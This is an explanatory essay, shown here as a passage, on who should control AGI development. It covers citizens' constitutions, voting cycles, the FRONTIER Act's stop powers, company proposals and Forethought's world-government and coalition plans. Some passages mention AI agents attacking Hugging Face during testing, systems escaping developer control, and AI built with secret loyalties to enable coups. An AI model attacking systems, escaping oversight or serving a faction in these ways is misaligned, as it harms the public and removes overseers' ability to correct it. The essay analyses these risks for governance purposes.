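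Level 2 would require rules for how Anthropic would edit the public's principles and when it could reject them. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting these rules beforehand. This seems a modest demand, since Anthropic and its partners had written criteria for deleting statements before the voting began.

Anthropic could have reached level 3 by promising to train its next released model on whatever constitution the process produced. Such a promise could expire after two years, or once a model passes a certain test.

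At level 4, the company also could not choose to skip a panel, and at level 5, the public would control the panels' timing and design.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding a company to a process that leaves participants uninformed or that an organised group could capture. By that standard, it was probably right not to make the 2023 constitution binding, since the people who wrote it had little chance to learn or deliberate. But a company can't use this excuse indefinitely, because it usually decides how much time and money to spend on the process.

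Frazier's proposal would shift more power than any of the experiments. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would select three constitutions, and the federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three. Companies could ignore the council by giving up federal contracts, but Frazier thinks few would.

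The council's choices would bind federal buyers, and each new council could keep, amend or replace the last one's constitutions. On a generous reading, that puts the council at level 4 for government purchasing. Its power over the companies would depend on how much they wanted federal contracts. The plan also shows the limits of doing without the state, since the pressure on companies would come from federal purchasing rules that officials would have to adopt.

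Others would also control part of the agenda, because council members would select constitutions rather than write them. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidate constitutions, while members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to do so. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would assess the candidates and could call the council back to consider amendments. If every company submitted much the same document, the council might have little to choose between.

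### Where the public could have a say

All these efforts concern a late stage, when a company adjusts a model it has already built. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examine the whole development process using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. For each stage, they ask what the options are, what sort of preferences people might have, and what form the decision should take.

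| Stage | What people could decide | A way to combine their views |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build the system, and what it must achieve before anyone uses it | A yes-or-no vote, or a vote on minimum standards |
| Data | Which kinds of data to use or exclude | Each person divides up an ideal mix, and a rule finds a fair compromise |
| Labelling | How to describe examples when annotators disagree | A vote, or a record of the whole range of answers |
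| Design and objectives | How to trade capability against cost, energy use or ease of explanation | A choice between workable designs, perhaps with a veto for large minorities |
| Alignment | Which values to train into the model | An election with several winners, in which the winners are principles |
| Release | Whether the finished system meets the agreed standards | A further collective decision |
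| Use | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Rules agreed in advance, since nobody can hold a vote on every reply |

The method of combining people's views can change the result. Suppose five groups must set the highest error rate they will accept in a system that screens job applications, and they propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The average is 6.2%. If the most lenient group exaggerates and proposes 50%, the average rises to 12.2%. The median, or middle value, is 3% in both cases. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based rules for such thresholds because they limit the effect of extreme or tactical votes.

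They also propose a way to test whether a finished system responds to the public at all. They treat the system as a function that takes a request, X, together with the stated preferences of n groups, P₁ to Pₙ, and gives an output, Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Researchers could test a system that takes in public preferences by comparing its output with what it produces when it receives none. If everyone prefers the output produced without preferences, the consultation has made things worse. This comparison is more useful than only checking that the system treats every group equally, because a system that ignores everyone would pass that check. Researchers could also check whether any group would have done better by staying silent. They could run both tests many times and count the failures.

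Bachmann and colleagues criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees of this sort. But they have not tried their own proposal on a real system, and they leave open who should count as affected and how much weight each group should get. Companies could also dismiss the public's view on a design by claiming that only one design would work.

Authorisation fits AGI less well than it fits a narrow tool. Bachmann and colleagues assume that a general-purpose system needs separate permission for each use. Separate permissions suit a model that one customer wants for hiring and another for teaching, but they do little about dangers that arise before anyone uses the system, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A public that wanted a say over AGI would have to vote on its training as well as its uses.

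### Whoever orders the votes picks the winner

Even a vote on whether and how fast to build AGI could leave the real power with its organisers. This can happen even when nearly two-thirds or more of voters are on the winning side of every vote, so opinion need not be as finely balanced as the equal blocs in the earlier example might suggest.

Suppose voters must choose between a pause in AGI development, a licence system, and a race to build AGI as fast as possible. Their preferences are as follows:

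- 35% prefer a pause, then a licence, then a race.
- 33% prefer a licence, then a race, then a pause.
- 32% prefer a race, then a pause, then a licence.

The pause beats the licence by 67 to 33, with the votes of the 35% and the 32%. The licence beats the race by 68 to 32, with the votes of the 35% and the 33%. The race beats the pause by 65 to 35, with the votes of the 33% and the 32%. Whichever option is chosen, a large majority would have preferred a particular alternative.

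An organiser who puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third can therefore obtain any result:

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause beats licence, 67 to 33 | Race beats pause, 65 to 35 | Race |
| Licence beats race, 68 to 32 | Pause beats licence, 67 to 33 | Pause |
| Race beats pause, 65 to 35 | Licence beats race, 68 to 32 | Licence |

Voters who see this coming can vote tactically, but the organiser can still get any of the three outcomes by changing the order of the votes. In the order that would produce a race without tactical voting, the 35% who most want a pause know that a pause would lose the second vote to a race, the outcome they like least. So they back the licence from the start. It wins the first vote by 68 to 32, then beats the race by the same margin. If everyone plans ahead like this, the order that used to produce a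 pause now produces a race, and the order that used to produce a licence now produces a pause.

The organiser could change the result even more easily by leaving an option off the ballot. The licence wins if the pause is left off, the race wins if the licence is left off, and the pause wins if the race is left off. In each case the organiser could truthfully announce that about two-thirds of voters had backed the result.

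Majority preferences don't always form a cycle like this. If everyone saw the licence as a compromise between a pause and a race, nobody would rank it last, and one option would beat both of the others. Here 32% rank it last. Real opinion on AGI may or may not form a cycle, but voters can't rule one out in advance, so they have reason to want a say in the order of the votes and the list of options. Bachmann and colleagues similarly want people to decide democratically who takes part at each stage and how much weight they get, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

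### How AI behaves, but not whether to build it

The company exercises asked participants how a chatbot should discuss vaccines or politics, but not whether or when the company should build its next model, which is the question critics care about most. The Odyssean Institute complains that OpenAI's programme treated AI as permanent and had no connection to decisions about releases, and compares it to "market research masquerading as a public good". Lazar and Pascal's objection about agenda control applies here too.

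OpenAI had a practical reason for the restriction. It could change a model's behaviour to match a recommendation and compare the result with the original, but it could hardly test a decision not to build AGI. Its 2023 announcement acknowledged that the public might also decide other matters, such as the distribution of benefits. The announcement described the grants as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, so on its account the exercises were never meant to settle whether to build AGI.

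Ovadya and colleagues add that companies and the public both need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. Their scale covers decisions about releases as well as behaviour, and they suggest that a democratic process might plausibly set the safety thresholds for releasing a more capable model. A company could therefore start with how its chatbot behaves and work up to its release policy. If people refused to help with the chatbot's behaviour until the public controlled release policy, the company would keep control of both.

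That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the experiments were worthless, since the bias results alone suggest that outsiders can improve a model. But if these are first steps, later ones should go further, and so far they have not. OpenAI described its 2023 grants as a step towards democratic oversight of AGI and, ultimately, superintelligence. Two years later, its Model Spec study still asked only about model behaviour, and the company still made the final decisions. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept public changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which matter most for safety.

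However, a rule about how an AI model behaves can also affect AI development. A citizens' panel might ask that a model refuse to help train a more powerful successor. A company could write this into a constitution as easily as a rule about politeness. If AI systems were doing much of the company's research, the rule would also slow the race to AGI. OpenAI's 2023 list of questions did not include any like this.

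## The view that elected governments should hold the brake

A company that forbids its model to help build a successor can later lift the ban, so supporters of a third view want such limits in law. They accept that private companies may build AGI, but they want the conditions set by representatives whom voters can remove. Those representatives would also hold stop authority, the legal power to halt the training, internal use or release of a model.

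### Why elected officials

A company that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue, so even executives who would like to slow down have a reason not to. A law can bind every company in a country at once. Amodei writes of his own industry that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

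Governments also have resources that companies lack. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons.

This view requires less of voters than the consent view does. They don't have to understand AGI in advance, because they can judge officials by results, as they do with banking or nuclear power. But that works only if the country can recover from a mistake. An election two years after an AI system has escaped its developer's control would come too late, so a brake that can only stop a system's release may not be enough. Three American proposals from 2026 differ sharply on this point.

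### An emergency brake in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It turns one part of a broader draft they released earlier into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

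The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on the largest. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

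A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The secretary could then stop the model's development, internal use or release in stages:

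1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the stop in force, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings.
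4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

A stop could therefore last up to 135 days before the secretary had to renew it. The company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

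Congress would receive every order within three days, but the bill requires the secretary to publish only the final ones. Voters might not learn of a provisional order while it was in force, which would make it harder for them to hold the secretary to account.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that its strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because the bill requires reports when a company loses control of a model. But the secretary could have halted OpenAI's work only by finding that its agents threatened harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. This high threshold protects companies from officials who panic, but it also prevents officials from halting work over smaller dangers.

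The bill has other gaps. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover equally dangerous models if engineers learned to build them with less computing power. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a court might have to decide whether the secretary could stop a training run before it passed that mark.

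The assessors' standard also raises a democratic problem. Assessors must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requires a value judgment about how large a chance of disaster to accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research, and the bill leaves much of that judgment to unelected private assessors.

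### An evaluator without a veto

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), OpenAI argues that choices about the pace of AI should be made "through democratic processes". It wants Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, permanent and better funded. Under its proposal, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

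CAISI would recommend precautions, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. A president could therefore allow every model to be released by leaving CAISI's posts unfilled, whereas under the Sanders and Casar ban bill the same neglect would prolong the pause.

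This plan gives nobody the authority to order a stop. OpenAI argues that governments first need reliable information, and that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually. An inexperienced agency could easily block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Congress could also use CAISI's findings to pass stronger laws later. But inexperience does not explain why CAISI could not block a release even after mandatory evaluations begin, because the plan already delays those evaluations until CAISI is competent to do them.

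The evaluations would also come too late to catch dangers that arise inside a company before release. OpenAI proposes separate, periodic assessments of internal use and of progress towards recursive self-improvement, by organisations that CAISI certifies. These assessments would give officials a warning but no power to act on it.

### Thresholds and a waiting period

Amodei proposed a slower pace in September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation:

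- Companies must assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test it, and the government may block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.
- A new, significantly more capable model may not help to improve future models until a waiting period has passed.
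- An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without the required safety and security.

The most detailed account of these powers outside the essay is a hostile one, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). It notes that the fifth principle would let the agency (Amodei suggests CAISI) block a model even if it posed no imminent danger. This is the largest difference from the FRONTIER Act, which requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. Amodei's principle instead requires a company to show that its precautions match what its model can do.

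The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the agency could lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction, because the wait gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

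How much it slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a successor would take T months to develop using only the old model, and the new model makes the work s times faster. With a wait of W months, during which staff carry on with the old model, the total time is:

time = T/s + W × (1 − 1/s)

If T is 12 months and the new model doubles the speed of research, the successor takes six months without a wait and 7.5 months with a three-month wait. If the new model speeds up research tenfold, the successor takes 1.2 months without the wait and 3.9 months with it. So the rule slows development only a little while people do most of the research, but a great deal once AI does most of it, which is when supporters most want a brake.

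But the wait never adds more than W months to a generation, so it cannot by itself give safety researchers years to catch up. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. The likely exception for safety work would need policing too, because research on controlling a model can also make it more useful.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they will be hard for companies to satisfy. He thinks a company determined to evade the rules could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Embedded evaluators might catch this, although he says companies have so far given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

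Hot Air raises a different concern, that many outside evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and would be policing its competitors. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring assessors to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and by having a congressional watchdog report on them every year. But each developer would still choose and hire its own assessor, so an assessor that wanted more business would have a reason to be lenient.

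### The same points compared

| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | An imminent catastrophic risk | Nothing | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities |
| Who orders it? | The secretary of commerce | Nobody; CAISI only recommends | A government agency, perhaps CAISI |
| Who reviews it? | The secretary at a hearing, then a federal court | Not applicable | A defined administrative process |
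| How long does it last? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not applicable; a late evaluation cannot delay release | Until the safeguards are adequate; separately, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| What does it reach? | Training, internal use and release | Mandatory evaluation before release, with no stop | Training, internal use and release |

Suppose a company has just trained a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems and wants to use it to build a successor. OpenAI's plan would let the company start that day, though a periodic assessment might later describe the work. The FRONTIER Act would also let it start, unless the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's principles would require it to wait at least about 60 days, and longer if its security fell short of the agency's requirements.

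### When the first AGI project becomes a government

All three proposals assume that a government stays more powerful than the companies it regulates. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if that stops being true. Forethought, a research organisation, argues as follows:

1. If developers can make AGI follow instructions, whoever builds it first has to decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
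2. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the project could gain a huge advantage over everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries' armies without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.
3. The project could then hand power back to others, but only if it chose to. Until it did, it would in effect be a world government.

The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how well one project can manage without outside suppliers. If competitors catch up within months, or the project runs short of chips, no world government follows. Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated takeoff.

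Forethought concludes that governments should lead the first project. Companies did not design their boards to exercise political power, and a chief executive with superintelligence could ignore the board. It also expects that a government would seize a private project that came close to such power, probably in haste and without its allies.

That last point partly works against the recommendation. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's government could stop it. A government-led project would not face that check. Forethought accepts a greater chance of a world government in return for a better one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely governments are to intervene in time.

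Forethought would give control to several governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country, mainly because the United States would probably refuse to give up that much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

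Another argument is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies representation by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But counting in multiples understates the importance of the people left out. A coalition representing 800 million people would exclude 7.2 billion, who have the same claim to a say under the all-affected principle.

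Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, the country whose population grew fastest could take over, because technology might make it possible to create new citizens very quickly, including digital ones. One vote per country would give small states far more power per person than large ones. The arrangement would also have a time limit, because people could design a lasting world government better after more thought and with AI's help. Forethought holds all these recommendations weakly. It argues only that the possibility of a world government makes them more desirable, not that they are desirable overall.

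### A coalition with most votes in Washington

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this view into a draft treaty. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global system of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

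The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

All the founders voting together would have 67%, just enough for a major decision. The rest of the world would have at most 48% without the United States, which would therefore have a veto. Countries and companies could buy 23% of the project's shares, but only countries would vote. If companies bought all 23% and the treaty left those shares out of the count, the American share would rise to about 67.5%. The United States could then reach the voting threshold alone, although it would still need the agreement of five other founders.

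The plan therefore adds physical brakes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures guard against an American takeover, but the kill switches would also give a hostile state nine governments to threaten or infiltrate.

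Forethought would replace the arrangement five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. If the project had become powerful enough to govern the world, its controllers could ignore this deadline unless other countries could still use the kill switches or withhold chips.

Forethought judges an international project to be the best feasible option, but says it is not confident about that. It admits that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international limit on one country's power. It also worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. The much larger training runs it proposes would bring AGI sooner, but it would accept this to get a lead big enough to allow pauses.

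### One department, the courts or the states

Supporters of stop authority disagree about who should hold it. Some favor a single federal department because a secretary can read classified evidence and issue an order the same day, and companies then have one set of rules to follow. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from improvised or vindictive orders, but if the secretary did nothing, no other federal official could act on those grounds.

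The president can dismiss the secretary, so the brake would work only under a president willing to use it. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and written findings partly address this complaint, but they do nothing about a secretary who refuses to act.

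Politicians also disagree about which department to trust. The FRONTIER Act names the Commerce Department, while a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would assign mandatory testing to the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A new agency could have a narrower mission than either department, but the White House told Congress in early 2026 not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes.

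Courts are harder for a president or a company to pressure, and they test evidence in public. But they move slowly and act only when someone sues. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, a company could ask a court to lift a stop, but nobody could ask a court to impose one that the secretary had declined to order.

Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Amodei wants to keep this liability even for companies that obey every safety rule. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want both a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability alone gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost many times its value.

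The most bitter argument is over whether federal law should override state laws. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The clause would also stop states from requiring their own approval before a company trains or releases a model. State attorneys general could still sue companies that broke some of the federal rules, but they could not issue emergency orders. The clause has no end date, whereas the sponsors' earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

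OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state rules on frontier safety. It argues that the most important risks are national or international, and that a single framework would give companies certainty. Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have preempted much state law, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

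Giving more authorities the power to stop a model reduces the chance of missing a dangerous one but increases the chance of stopping a safe one. Suppose one authority would fail to stop 20% of dangerous models and would wrongly stop 5% of safe ones. If three such authorities judged independently and any of them could order a stop, they would miss fewer than 1% of the dangerous models but wrongly stop about 14% of the safe ones. Someone who fears catastrophe more than delay should therefore prefer several authorities to one. In practice the authorities would often rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

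A state would also have more power over a model's release than over its training. California could discourage companies from releasing a model by barring residents from using it, because few companies would want to give up so large a market. But a company could move training to a data centre in a state that permitted it.

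## The view that democratic control is the wrong instrument

Every plan for a federal or state brake on AGI development assumes that the public or its elected officials should control that brake. Critics doubt this for different reasons, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. One trusts government agencies more than citizens' panels, another distrusts the agencies, and others fear what an elected government could do with AGI.

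### Against more participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich, a philosopher, has five objections:

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a need to make anything legitimate.
2. It overlaps with institutions that already exist.
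3. Participation uses so many resources that it leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the demand.

The point about legitimacy is strongest where a company has no power to force anyone to do anything. People who dislike a music app can delete it, so they hardly need a vote on its design. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, adds that participation is too weak where coercion is involved, as in law enforcement, and that democratic institutions and law should decide those cases. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish two reasons for letting the people affected choose an AI system's values: they may choose better, and their choice may prevent illegitimate authority or coercion. AGI differs from a music app because a company developing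 it could expose everyone to a grave risk, and the company would need some justification for doing so even if it had no power to coerce anyone.

Existing institutions also oversee AGI development less than they oversee most uses of AI. A regulator already oversees a bank that uses AI to approve loans, but no American official has to approve the training of a more capable model.

The time participation takes is a more serious problem. If citizens took part in a hundred decisions about AI each year and spent two hours on each, they would give up 200 hours, or five full working weeks. Retired people can spare that more easily than a parent with two jobs, so the process would favour people with free time. The paper *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and that they should spend more on consultation where an AI system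 poses more risk. By that rule, AGI would justify an expensive process, but for a few large decisions rather than hundreds of small ones.

In the OpenAI study, people judged chatbot answers without considering their wider effects, which is a small example of the short-sightedness that worries Himmelreich. Discrimination illustrates his last objection most clearly. If a hiring system unfairly rejects disabled applicants, they need a court that can order compensation, and a majority vote might go against them.

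Himmelreich's objections apply mainly to one of the four meanings of "democratising AI", the democratisation of governance, and particularly to direct participation in it. They also apply to opening up development, but not to spreading the use of AI or its profits. He does not want companies to decide everything, and concludes that the administrative and executive parts of government should become more democratic, which is closer to an accountable regulator than to a citizens' panel. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly favours indirect democratic oversight, because participation could be costly and a heavy burden on citizens.

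Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but argue that many sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. Himmelreich's argument is still a reason not to ask the public about everything, but it is no reason to deny elected governments the power to stop a training run. If anything, it supports giving that power to a well-run agency.

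### Who counts as the public

Even a perfect vote needs a list of voters, which the voters cannot draw up themselves. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings observed in *The Approach to Self-Government* (1956) that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are, and the political theorist Frederick Whelan examined this difficulty in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). If someone proposes that the whole world should vote on AGI, somebody must first decide whether Americans or the whole world will vote on that proposal. Another vote could settle the question, but it would need a list of voters too. At some point the electorate has to be fixed by other means, which in practice have usually been wars, treaties and accidents of history.

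Excluding people abroad from a national vote hardly matters for most laws, because most of the effects stay within the country's borders, but the effects of AGI would extend beyond them. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*), so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 95.8% of the people affected.

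No institution could organise the nearly worldwide electorate that Goodin's solution implies. The political theorist Sarah Song argues in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012) that the state should remain the boundary of the electorate, partly because states secure the rights and solidarity people need to take part as equals. Kenyans would then have no say over an American company, although Americans would have a vote that works. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the legal scholar Ingolf Pernice holds that democracy must not end at the state border and that constitutional principles should apply at every level, from the local community to global governance. For AGI this might mean national laws on companies and a treaty on cross-border risks.

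Supporters of national control can reply that the same problem is worse under the alternatives. No democratic procedure chose the people who elect a company's directors, and a vote among a dozen directors excludes even more of humanity than a vote among 340 million Americans.

The boundary problem is also a much stronger objection to a country that claims to consent to AGI on the world's behalf than to one that only restrains its own companies. When Congress forbids an American company to train a model, it uses authority it already has over the company. Foreigners might have to wait longer for a cure, but Congress has not exposed them to a new danger. When Congress approves the same training run, it helps impose a risk on foreigners, who cannot vote it out of office.

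### Regulation that suits the largest companies

David Sacks, an entrepreneur who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, believes the leading companies want regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account in his favour. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He also says heavy regulation could make America lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

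When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told him and Altman to slow down without waiting for a law. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down on their own because they have a duopoly at the frontier, and that the threat of lawsuits and customers' wish for predictable models already give them reasons to do so. Demanding their preferred rules first, he wrote, would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

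This charge often comes with an argument about costs. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that defends Sacks, argues that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of one that earned $50 million. The column also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (major airline).

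Lawmakers can deal with much of the cost problem by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require an independent assessor only for the largest developers. For a company at the Act's $5 billion revenue threshold, the same $20 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue. The column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to regulation, but also says it made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so Meta could afford an audit. If Sacks is right that only two companies are at the frontier, rules limited to the frontier would apply only to those two. Costs could still hurt a smaller developer that trained a very large model, because some of the Act's other duties would apply to it.

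Exemptions do not stop companies from gaining influence over the regulator itself. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would receive frontier models up to 30 days before release. Industry would probably provide most of its funding, and the companies would help develop its first tests. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*, a critical blog post, compares it with FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and which Hassabis used as his model. Member firms paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, about 59% of its operating revenue. The post also cites a study by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. Tuch took this as a failure of self-regulation, though it could also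 mean that bankers behaved well.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart propose a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency and also encourage competition. Officials with both duties would have a reason to notice when a safety rule was protecting incumbents. Congress could also fund the agency, so that no company could threaten its budget. But the agency would still need specialists, and many of them would have worked for the companies it regulated or would hope to.

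Regulatory capture therefore remains a serious objection to industry-funded assessors, as does the cost argument to rules without a size threshold. Neither justifies having no regulator, because without one the companies already have the control that capture would give them. Sacks would answer that courts and customers keep companies in check. That may be true when a product is unreliable, but if a catastrophe costs more than a company owns, the company cannot pay for it.

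### A government that voters cannot remove

A regulator that companies can't capture might still be dangerous under the wrong president. Elected leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would need the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and many would refuse. Their refusals would matter less if AI systems could do their jobs.

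Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) on how this could happen, even in an established democracy. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. People could still vote, but they could not enforce the result.

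Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers it most dangerous to give control of AI companies to the people who already control the US armed forces and intelligence services. A bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would be a partial step in that direction. It would let the secretary of homeland security order AI products slowed, suspended or shut down, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

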